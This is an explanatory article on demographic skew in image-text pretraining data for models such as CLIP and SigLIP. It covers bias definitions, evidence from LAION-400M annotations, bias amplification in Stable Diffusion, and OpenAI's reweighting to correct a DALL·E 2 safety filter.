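# Data balancing against demographic bias in image-text pretraining: the interventions tried and their results

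## Image-text training data and two kinds of demographic skew

Many computer vision systems are built on models that learned from image-text pairs, which are images from the web with their captions or alt-text. The best known of these models is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, are closely related. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses hundreds of millions or billions of pairs.

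These pairs were not sampled to represent the human population. Some groups of people appear more often than others, and some appear mostly with certain words, so that "engineer" tends to occur with men and "nurse" with women. Data balancing tries to correct this by changing which pairs the model trains on or how much each pair counts. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender, age or skin tone, and the labels for these attributes nearly always reflect the perception of an annotator or classifier rather than the person's own description.

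### Where the pairs come from

Most public collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. The text is usually alt-text, the HTML text that browsers show when an image cannot load and that screen readers speak aloud to visually impaired users. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) described how they built what was then the largest public dataset. They extracted the image tags that had alt-text, detected the language and downloaded the images, then dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. Finally, they used an existing CLIP model to discard English pairs whose image and text had a similarity below 0.28 (0.26 for other languages). This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion were in English. LAION later released a cleaned version of about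 5.5 billion pairs after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the original, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts.

DataComp's CommonPool contains 12.8 billion pairs from the same archive. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the pool's curators removed pairs flagged by toxicity filters and images that duplicated ones in standard test sets. They did not apply a CLIP threshold, leaving that choice to whoever trains on the pool.

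OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that they searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query, for 400 million in all. This cap is a form of balancing, but across words rather than people. For example, it limits the number of pairs collected for the query "doctor" but does not control the demographics of the doctors pictured.

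Alt-text is also a poor record of who is in a picture. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that many websites ignore the accessibility guidelines for it, and a caption may be just a product name or a string of search keywords. Researchers therefore have to estimate the demographic make-up of such a dataset, usually with classifiers whose errors carry over into every later figure.

### How CLIP and SigLIP learn

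CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the two vectors of a true pair together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch gives about a billion image-caption combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs.

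For each image, CLIP computes its similarity to every caption in the batch and converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The loss is low when the true caption gets most of the probability. The same calculation then runs the other way, from each caption to all the images. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the image and text vectors of pair $i$, both scaled to length one, $N$ for the batch size and $t$ for a learned scale, the loss is

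$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right).$$

The sums in the denominators make every caption compete with all the others. SigLIP drops this competition. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each cell of the grid as a separate yes-or-no question, whether this image and this caption belong together:

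$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}\right),$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise. Since nearly all the answers are "no", the learned offset $b$ starts at −10, so that the untrained model already considers a match very unlikely. The practical gain is in memory and in results at smaller batch sizes: the sigmoid loss did clearly better than the softmax loss below about 16,000 pairs per batch, and the gap closed above that.

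Neither formula contains a term for gender or race. Demographic skew comes from the image-text pairs. If most pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men, training moves the vector for "engineer" towards the visual features men share, because this lowers the loss.

### What the models are for

In zero-shot classification the user writes the candidate labels as captions, typically "A photo of a dog" and the like, and the model picks the one whose vector lies closest to the image's. No training on the task is necessary. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark this way without using any of its 1.28 million training images. The probability of caption $k$ is again a softmax, this time over the user's list:

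$$p_k=\frac{e^{\langle z^v,\,z^t_k\rangle/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{\langle z^v,\,z^t_j\rangle/T}},$$

with $z^v$ the image vector, $z^t_k$ the vector of caption $k$ and $T$ a learned temperature. Retrieval uses the same similarities to search a large collection, for the right caption given an image or the right image given a caption.

The encoders are also used in larger systems, including pipelines that produce training data, as in LAION's similarity filter, and chatbots that accept pictures. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, pass the output of a SigLIP 2 image encoder through a small two-layer network into a Qwen3 language model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model.

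Multimodal models may not keep relying on separately pretrained vision encoders. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, describe these encoders as still the usual choice, but found that an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did equally well at the same total compute. Their joint training still used images from the web, but with captions that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote to replace the alt-text. Who appears in the images could therefore still matter, but at a different stage of training.

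It is less clear how much of an encoder's bias carries over into the finished system. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, note that bias in a model's vectors often does not appear in tasks that use those vectors, but that there is no guarantee that it never will.

### Representation bias and association bias

A dataset of 1,000 pictures of people might contain 600 of men, 120 of them captioned "engineer", and 400 of women, 20 of them captioned "engineer". This dataset has two separate skews. It contains more pictures of men than of women, and a picture of a man is more likely to be captioned "engineer" (20% versus 5%).

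Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give each a definition. Let $s_k$ be 1 if an example belongs to group $k$ and 0 if not, and let $\pi_k$ be the share that group ought to have. Representation bias in the data is the largest gap between target and actual share:

$$\max_k\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\right|.$$

If the target is 50%, a 60% share for men and a 40% share for women are each off by 10 points. The groups may overlap, so one list can include genders, age bands and skin tones.

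Association bias concerns labels. Let $y_r$ be 1 if label $r$, such as an occupation, applies to the example. The bias is the largest difference in how often any label occurs inside a group and outside it:

$$\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\right|.$$

20% of the men are engineers, compared with 5% of the women, so the association bias is 15 percentage points. Equal numbers of men and women would not by themselves close this gap. If 100 of 500 men and 25 of 500 women are engineers, the data has no representation bias but still has 15 points of association bias.

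Because the measure subtracts rates, it is insensitive to rare labels. If 0.4% of men and 0.1% of women were pilots, the ratio would be four to one, as for the engineers, but the bias would be only 0.3 percentage points. Any single occupation is rare in web data, so a strong stereotype can produce a small bias value.

The definitions for a trained model replace counts with predictions. Write $f_k(x)$ for the probability the model gives to group $k$ on input $x$. Model representation bias is then

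$$\max_k\left|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\right|.$$

A model's representation bias is a different kind of quantity, despite the shared name. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure it mostly on pictures that contain no person, with "man" and "woman" as the candidate captions. They argue that a model should give the two captions equal probability when a picture contains no evidence for either. A model that gives "man" an average probability of 0.6 over pictures of kettles and bridges has a representation bias of 10 points.

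Model association bias compares the predictions for a label across groups:

$$\max_{k,r}\left|\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\right|.$$

Radford and colleagues found something close to this in the original CLIP, though they counted final labels instead of averaging probabilities. When they included crime-related labels such as "thief" and "criminal" among the candidates for 10,000 face photographs, CLIP assigned one to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women, a gap of 6.7 points. Using both versions of the definition, one can check whether a 15-point gap in the data leads to a smaller, equal or larger gap in the model. Researchers call a larger gap in the model bias amplification.

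### Reweighting, subsampling and filtering

Reweighting keeps every pair but multiplies its contribution to the training loss by a weight, so pairs from a scarce group can count double and pairs from a common group can count half. Subsampling keeps each pair with a chosen probability and drops the rest, so it can only balance groups by discarding pairs from the common ones. Filtering removes every pair that fails a test, such as one for safety, language or image-caption match. Even a test unrelated to demographics changes each group's share of the data if one group's images fail it more often.

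Giving a pair a weight of one half has the same effect on average as keeping it with probability one half, but the two can differ in practice. Some researchers doubt that reweighting does much in big networks, because a model large enough to fit every training example perfectly reaches the best possible loss whatever the weights are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reply that a model that sees billions of pairs only a few times never fits them all perfectly. They still chose subsampling, because earlier work on ordinary classifiers had found that it tends to do better. In contrastive training, dropping a pair also removes it as a wrong answer for the other pairs in its batch, whereas a pair with a reduced weight may still count fully in the denominators of their losses.

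Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) refers to "filtering techniques" against representation and association bias, though "subsampling" would be closer.

### Choosing the target

The example has 10 points of representation bias only because its target is 50%. Equal shares are the simplest target. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) chose them for *FairFace*, a face dataset with seven race groups of similar size, and stopped collecting photographs from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Population shares are an alternative, but someone must decide whether to use the population of a country, the world or a profession. A developer who has applied a safety filter might aim only to restore the shares from before filtering, which would correct the skew the filter added but leave the skew already present in the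 web data. If men made up 60% of the unfiltered pictures, the 1,000 pictures in the example would have no representation bias by this standard.

No statistic can determine which of these to use. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave $\pi$ open in their definitions because the right value depends on context, and they say that fairness "cannot be reduced to statistical metrics".

Association bias also depends on a choice of target. Its formula has no $\pi$ only because the target is fixed at zero difference. Many people would accept that target for "engineer", but it would be absurd for "mother" and "father", and a model that met it could no longer tell the two captions apart. Someone therefore has to list the labels that ought to be independent of the attribute. That list can never be complete. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite the view that balancing all possible co-occurrences of attributes is infeasible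 outside a laboratory.

### Test sets, and the trouble with an open vocabulary

To measure bias in a model, researchers need pictures of people whose perceived attributes are already on record. Four collections recur:

- FairFace has 108,501 faces, mainly from Flickr, with race, gender and age labels on which at least two of three crowd workers agreed.
- UTKFace is smaller, with about 20,000 faces and labels for the same three attributes.
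- MIAP covers whole scenes from the Open Images dataset. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, had annotators box every visible person and record perceived gender presentation and age range.
- FACET, by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), has 32,000 images with 50,000 people in 52 classes such as guitarist or nurse, labelled for perceived skin tone, age group and gender presentation. Its terms forbid any use in training.

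Separate tests measure accuracy. ImageNet tests classification into 1,000 categories, few of which involve people. COCO and Flickr30K (often just "Flickr") test retrieval. Both pair everyday photographs with five captions each, according to *From Show to Tell* (2021), and COCO has more than 120,000 images. The usual score is recall at $k$, the percentage of queries for which a correct answer is among the top $k$ results. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report that more than 40% of COCO-style retrieval images contain people, so changing the number of people in the training data can affect classification and retrieval scores differently.

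The standard fairness measures were developed for classifiers and assume a fixed, known set of outputs. Demographic parity requires a decision $\hat{Y}$ to be positive equally often in both groups, $P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=0)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=1)$. Equality of odds requires the same among people with the same true outcome $Y$, so it also assumes that a true outcome exists. CLIP has no fixed set of outputs because its users write their own labels, and a label such as "suspicious person" has no true answer for a photograph of a face.

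The result can also change with the other captions on the list, because they all share one softmax. In the experiment with crime-related labels, Radford and colleagues also included animal names, and the model put 35.0% of children aged three to nine into one of these crime-related or non-human categories. When they added the label "child" without changing the model, the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. SigLIP's training loss does not make captions compete in this way, but zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically does, because it also applies a softmax over the candidates, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains.

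Measured association bias depends on the list of captions as well as the model, so two studies with different lists can get different results for the same model. In their CLIP experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compare each occupation separately with an empty caption. This keeps the occupations from competing with one another, but hardly any real user would ask the model to make that comparison.

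## How much model bias follows from the data: evidence from LAION-400M

Data balancing can only remove bias that a model takes from its training data. If most of the bias came from the loss function, the size of the network or the wording of users' queries, changing the mix of image-text pairs would achieve little. Measuring how much comes from the data requires comparing the skew in a dataset with the skew in models trained on it, and until recently no public dataset as large as LAION-400M had the necessary labels. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced them in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION published this dataset of about 400 million pairs before LAION-5B. It distributes links rather than images, and some links stop working, so the copy the researchers used, from September 2022, holds 375.7 million pairs.

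### Labelling the people in 108 million images

The researchers first ran an object detector, YOLO11, which draws a box around each person it finds. They accepted fairly uncertain detections to avoid missing people. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels did not reliably agree with human ones. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One annotator checked 200 images and judged the detections correct in 82.5% of them. The detector had boxed something that was not a person in 10% and missed someone in 7.5%.

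For gender, three multimodal language models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) labelled the same sample of 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". Their labels matched for about 73% of the boxes. Girrbach and colleagues assembled 100,000 images, 25,000 per label, mostly from these matching boxes. They fine-tuned a small SigLIP model on 80% of the images, then used it to label the whole dataset.

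The classifier labelled 97.2% of the held-out images correctly, but this was an easy test because the labelling models had already agreed about most of them. It matched 95% of the human labels in Phase, a set of annotated web photographs, and 90% of those in FACET, where Girrbach and colleagues suspect errors in the human labels.

Race and ethnicity were harder to label. For each of seven categories, the researchers searched the alt-text for country names and related terms, took a million boxes, and kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the search term suggested. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier was 87.4% accurate.

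Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On race and ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between human and classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier agrees with a person almost as well as a second person does, though neither figure is high. People disagreed most about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about East Asian versus Southeast Asian. On gender, the classifier and the annotators disagreed over the "mixed" and "unclear" labels but never confused "male" with "female".

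The classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, and this error matters more than its frequency suggests. If the classifier tends to label a half-hidden person in a suit as a man, the link between suits and men will be stronger in the counts than in the pictures. Errors of this kind push the counts towards the stereotype, so they do not average out over 200 million boxes.

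Classifier accuracy on clean portraits is a poor guide to accuracy on web photographs. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a classifier trained on FairFace and a zero-shot CLIP classifier both got 95–96% of races and over 99% of genders right on 1,832 AI-generated faces. The prompts had specified the demographics of those faces, whereas a crop from a web photograph may show the back of a head. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes a method for auditing face datasets that uses a manually labelled sample to correct for classifier error, and notes that the correction can reveal additional bias as well as remove false alarms.

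### What LAION-400M contains

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Men make up roughly 55% of the boxes with a clear gender, so the representation bias is about 5 points relative to an equal split. The classifier labeled race and ethnicity "unclear" for more than half of the boxes. White people account for about 28% of all boxes, around four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier also mislabeled White people as "unclear" more often than it did other groups, so their true share is probably higher.

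The associations are much more lopsided than the headcounts. Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest", and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. Men appeared 57% more often than expected. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected, and Black people appeared 51% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often than expected.

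The list includes "prosecution" and "acquittal", so some of these captions must concern lawyers, victims or police officers. The figures therefore do not measure how often a caption calls the person in the picture a criminal. But CLIP's training loss pulls the picture and the crime word together whether or not the caption does so.

Whether the captions are worse for men or women depends on the kind of harm counted. Leaving out neutral captions, 33% of captions of men were negative in tone, against 21% for women and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. A hate-speech classifier, however, gave higher scores to captions of women. Much of what it flagged was sexual content, and its training had focused on hatred of women and immigrants.

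### From skewed words to skewed models

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether a word's skew in the data predicts its skew in a model. They took words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists and kept those that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, 2,261 from the longer list and 356 from the shorter. The test has four steps:

1. Find all captions that contain the word, and keep those whose image shows only men or only women.
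2. Calculate the share of these images that show women. This is the dataset bias for the word.
3. Measure how much closer the word's vector in CLIP lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men.
4. Plot the model's bias against the dataset's bias for all the words, and fit a straight line.

For the third step they used a standardised difference. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and a picture's vector. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{women}}(c)$ be the average similarity of word $c$ to the pictures of women, $\bar{s}_{\text{men}}(c)$ its average similarity to the pictures of men, and $\sigma(c)$ the standard deviation of its similarities to all these pictures. The model's bias for the word is then

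$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{women}}(c)-\bar{s}_{\text{men}}(c)}{\sigma(c)}.$$

A positive value means that CLIP places the word closer to women. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the values comparable across words whose similarities vary by different amounts.

The fit was good. On the longer list of words, $R^2$ was 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself, 0.64 with pictures from Phase and 0.57 with pictures from CausalFaces, which contains only faces. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

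Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They generated at least 100 images per word with prompts like "A picture of a sailor" and counted the women. $R^2$ was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Stable Diffusion was trained on data from LAION-5B, so this comparison assumes that words and genders go together in much the same way there as in LAION-400M.

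$R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every word lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average over all words. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that 60–70% of gender bias can be "linearly predicted" from the data. The conference abstract of *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* uses "linearly explained", which is easier to misread to mean that balanced data would remove 60–70% of the bias.

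$R^2$ cannot support that promise, because the fitted line may have any slope and intercept. A model that doubled every gap in the data would get the same $R^2$ as one that copied the gaps exactly, and so would a model that shifted every word towards men by a fixed amount. Both CLIP and Stable Diffusion show signs of such a shift. Words that occur about equally often with men and women tended to lean male in CLIP, and many words that occur mostly with women still gave mostly men in Stable Diffusion. Equalising the counts for a word might therefore leave it with a male lean. The CLIP evidence is only suggestive, because the zero point also depends on which pictures are used to represent each gender.

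The remaining 30–40% of the variance does not measure bias from sources other than the data, because label errors and words with several meanings also scatter the points around the line. A word can also pick up a skew indirectly, from other words that often occur with it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, so Girrbach and colleagues expect modelling these indirect links to help more.

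Measured bias also depends on the test images. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that masking 10% of the objects in test images, or slightly blurring the backgrounds, changed bias scores for CLIP models by up to 43%. Part of $d(c)$ may therefore come from backgrounds, such as kitchens and offices, rather than from the people in the images.

The fit was much worse for the words that cause most concern. The correlation between dataset and model was positive but low for 59 crime words, and similarly low for 42 personality traits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. The narrow range probably contributes too, because all but one of the crime words lean male in both the data and the model, which leaves little variation to predict. The data can therefore account for crime words leaning male as a group, but it poorly predicts which of them lean most.

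The test was inconclusive for race. Too few captions combine a given social category with a person the classifier labelled non-White, so the dataset bias of most words is too uncertain for comparison. The finding that crime words go with Middle Eastern and Black people avoids this problem by pooling 63 words, but it describes only the dataset. It remains unknown whether racial skew carries over into models as regularly as gender skew does, and Girrbach and colleagues suggest testing this with controlled experiments on rebalanced data.

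Even a perfect fit would only be a correlation across words in one fixed dataset. Nobody changed the share of women among the pictures of engineers and trained a new model on the result. A word that occurs mostly with men also tends to occur with male names, beards and ties, and CLIP could learn its skew from any of them. Balancing the numbers of men and women would not necessarily remove those other links. The correlation makes it plausible that balancing would work, and for gender considerably more plausible than before, but only training on altered data can show that it does.

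### When captions and prompts differ

A model can also look more biased than its data because the comparison is unfair. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) examined this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and a set of 62 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training images whose captions mention it and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to classify gender and kept only images with a single face and a confident prediction. In a check on 200 images, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view of seven people.

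They measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split. With $G$ for the percentage of women among the generated images and $T$ for the percentage among the training images, it is

$$|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample but 2.6% of those generated with the prompt above, an amplification of 18 points. Over all occupations and prompts, version 1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 points.

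Seshadri and colleagues traced much of this to the way people write captions. About 60% of the captions indicate the person's gender through a name, a pronoun or a word like "woman", more often when the gender is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The share of men is therefore higher among images captioned with only the plain word "mechanic" than among all images of mechanics, and the prompts also used only the plain word.

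When the researchers left out captions that reveal gender, average amplification fell to 8.66 points. When they instead chose the captions closest in wording to the prompts, it fell to 6.76, and with both changes to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68. This last figure makes the model look less biased than it is, since many of those captions state the gender and the model followed such instructions 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

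So most, but not all, of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch. For two of the four prompts, the amplification that remained after both changes was too large to attribute to chance. The averages also leave out occupations whose skew changed direction, which include some of the largest departures from the data. For example, women made up 65.2% of the supervisors in the training sample but only 5–18% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt.

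Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate the influence of the text encoder either. Stable Diffusion reads its prompts through a CLIP text encoder that OpenAI trained on undisclosed data, and this encoder may add its own bias. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that in CLIP's text vectors, "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.971 to "male firefighter" and 0.919 to "female firefighter", while "nurse" is closer to the female version. The same uncertainty affects the Stable Diffusion results of Girrbach and colleagues. Rebalancing LAION would not change the text encoder, which is already trained.

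These findings mean that data balancing has to account for captions as well as the numbers of men and women. If a developer equalised men and women among pictures of mechanics, but the women's captions still said "female mechanic", a user who typed just "mechanic" might still get mostly men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest considering users' prompts when curating data, or rewriting captions to resemble those prompts.

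Amplification relative to the training data also differs from amplification relative to society. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four versions of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics and finds that they under-represent women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. For example, women hold 48% of scientist jobs but made up only 1–18% of the generated scientists. Women made up 33% of the scientists in Seshadri and colleagues' training sample, so part of that gap was already present in the web images.

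### Model size, data size and data source

Another way to look for the influence of the data is to compare models trained on different datasets. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a family of public models trained with the same loss on LAION data. The comparison covers a small image encoder (ViT-B/32) and a large one (ViT-L/14), 400 million and 2 billion training pairs, and OpenAI's and LAION's data. The paper reports results for six of the eight possible combinations.

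The models had to match photographs of people to crime-related and other labels. The photographs came from FairFace and from PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures that show people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. Al Sahili and colleagues measured skew as a relative gap between groups. If a model calls 12% of one group and 8% of another criminal, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race they averaged over all pairs of groups. Their results for crime labels were:

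| Training data and encoder | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 400M, small | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| OpenAI 400M, large | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| LAION-400M, small | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| LAION-400M, large | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| LAION-2B, small | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| LAION-2B, large | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

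A larger encoder reduced gender skew in the models trained on OpenAI's data but mostly increased it in those trained on LAION. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs raised the skew in six of eight comparisons, so more data of the same kind did not dilute the bias. At equal size, LAION's data gave more gender skew than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons and less racial skew in three of four. (The abstract gives the opposite direction for data source, which these results contradict.)

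Relative gaps can make small differences look large. On FairFace, the large LAION-2B model has a gender skew of 2.65 but assigned crime labels to only 3% of faces, whereas OpenAI's large model has a skew of 0.23 but assigned them to 13%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the gender gap is roughly 3 percentage points for each model, so the two are about equally biased by the subtraction measure of association bias.

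Each row is also a single released model, so we don't know how much the numbers would vary if the same model were trained again. FairFace and PATA also often disagree, which is another reason for caution. Still, larger comparisons support the broad conclusion that the choice of data matters. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reached it with 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* covers 43 models and reports that human-like snap judgements of a face's trustworthiness appeared only in those trained on the largest dataset.

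These results do not show which property of the data is responsible. OpenAI's collection and LAION differ in search terms, filters and probably their mix of people, and Al Sahili and colleagues did not count the men and women in either. Isolating the effect of demographic balance requires keeping the source fixed and changing only the balance.

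## Reweighting to correct a safety filter: DALL·E 2

In 2022 OpenAI found that a text-to-image model trained on filtered data was more biased than one trained on the same data unfiltered. The company was preparing DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and wanted to keep it from drawing sexual and violent pictures. To check its filters, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Alex Nichol described the results for OpenAI in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022).

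### What the filters removed

The filters were image classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, the team started with a few hundred positive and negative examples, then had people label more images that the classifier had flagged or was likely to miss. The team set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this produced many false positives, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

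The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But it also produced almost only images of men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model had produced more images of men than of women.

To see how far the problem extended, the team counted selected words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters looked only at the images, but the count took just a few minutes because every image had a caption. After filtering, "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

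These figures confirm the direction of the change but hardly explain its size. If the two words had been equally common at first, filtering would have reduced "woman" from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. That seems too small a shift to explain why the generated executives went from mostly men to almost all men. The filters may have removed a larger share of the women among pictures of executives, or the model may have exaggerated the change. OpenAI published neither the number of images it generated nor a count for captions about executives, so neither explanation can be checked.

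OpenAI offered two explanations for why the filter removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. Even if men and women were equally common in the original data, more of the women's pictures might be sexualised, so an accurate filter would remove more of them. Or the classifiers might be biased because of how OpenAI built them or defined the categories. A better classifier would solve the second problem but not the first. OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed. Since most of the removed images were harmless, many of the removed pictures of women were probably harmless too.

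### Turning a classifier into weights

OpenAI corrected for the filter by reweighting the remaining images so that their distribution resembled that of the unfiltered dataset. In its example, a dataset has 500 photos each of cats and dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. A model trained on the remaining 250 cats and 125 dogs would draw cats twice as often as dogs. Counting the loss on each dog photo twice restores the balance.

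This is easy when someone knows that dogs are the group to correct. OpenAI wanted a method that would find the affected groups by itself. Let $p_u(x)$ be the density of image $x$ in the unfiltered data, roughly how common such images are, and $p_f(x)$ its density in the filtered data. If each filtered image has the weight $p_u(x)/p_f(x)$, the average loss $\ell$ becomes what it would have been on unfiltered data:

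$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_f}\left[\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]=\int p_f(x)\,\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}[\ell(x)].$$

Nobody can calculate the density of a photograph directly, but a classifier can estimate the ratio. OpenAI drew images from both datasets in equal numbers and trained a classifier to predict which dataset each came from. Write $U$ for the unfiltered set and $F$ for the filtered one. By Bayes' rule, the correct probabilities are

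$$P(U\mid x)=\frac{\tfrac12\,p_u(x)}{\tfrac12\,p_u(x)+\tfrac12\,p_f(x)},\qquad P(F\mid x)=\frac{\tfrac12\,p_f(x)}{\tfrac12\,p_u(x)+\tfrac12\,p_f(x)}.$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominators and the halves, which leaves the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(U\mid x)}{P(F\mid x)}=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}.$$

With unequal sampling the halves would not cancel, and one would have to multiply the odds by $P(F)/P(U)$.

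In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered photos and 1/3 of the filtered ones. A classifier that recognises only the species should give a dog photo a probability of 0.6 of being from the unfiltered set, and so a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A cat photo gets a probability of 3/7 and a weight of 0.75, so each dog photo again counts twice as much as each cat photo. In OpenAI's own example, a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because such an image is four times as likely to appear in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data.

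The weights are sensitive to classifier errors when the predicted probability is close to 1. If the classifier outputs 0.9 where 0.8 is correct, the weight rises from 4 to 9. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), which uses a similar method, therefore recommends checking on held-out images that the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies. OpenAI did not report such a check.

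The derivation also assumes that the loss is a sum over single images. This is true for an image generator but not for CLIP, so the same weights would not exactly reproduce CLIP's training on the unfiltered data.

### Why the classifier had to be weak

A classifier that did this job perfectly would have been useless. Let $k(x)$ be the chance that the filter keeps an image like $x$, and $K$ the share of all images it keeps. Then $p_f(x)=p_u(x)\,k(x)/K$, and the weight is

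$$w(x)=\frac{K}{k(x)}.$$

The filter always makes the same decision about the same image. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would predict with certainty that every surviving image would survive, so $k(x)=1$ for all of them. Each would get the same weight, about 0.95 for DALL·E 2, and the weighting would have no effect on training.

The correction works only if the classifier distinguishes groups of images rather than individual ones. A classifier that detects only whether an image shows a dog will assign every dog image the average survival rate for dogs, 25%, and reweighting the surviving dog images then compensates for the missing ones. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe, a single layer trained on the vectors from a small CLIP model. The probe was intended to detect broad categories affected by the filters without making confident predictions about any particular image.

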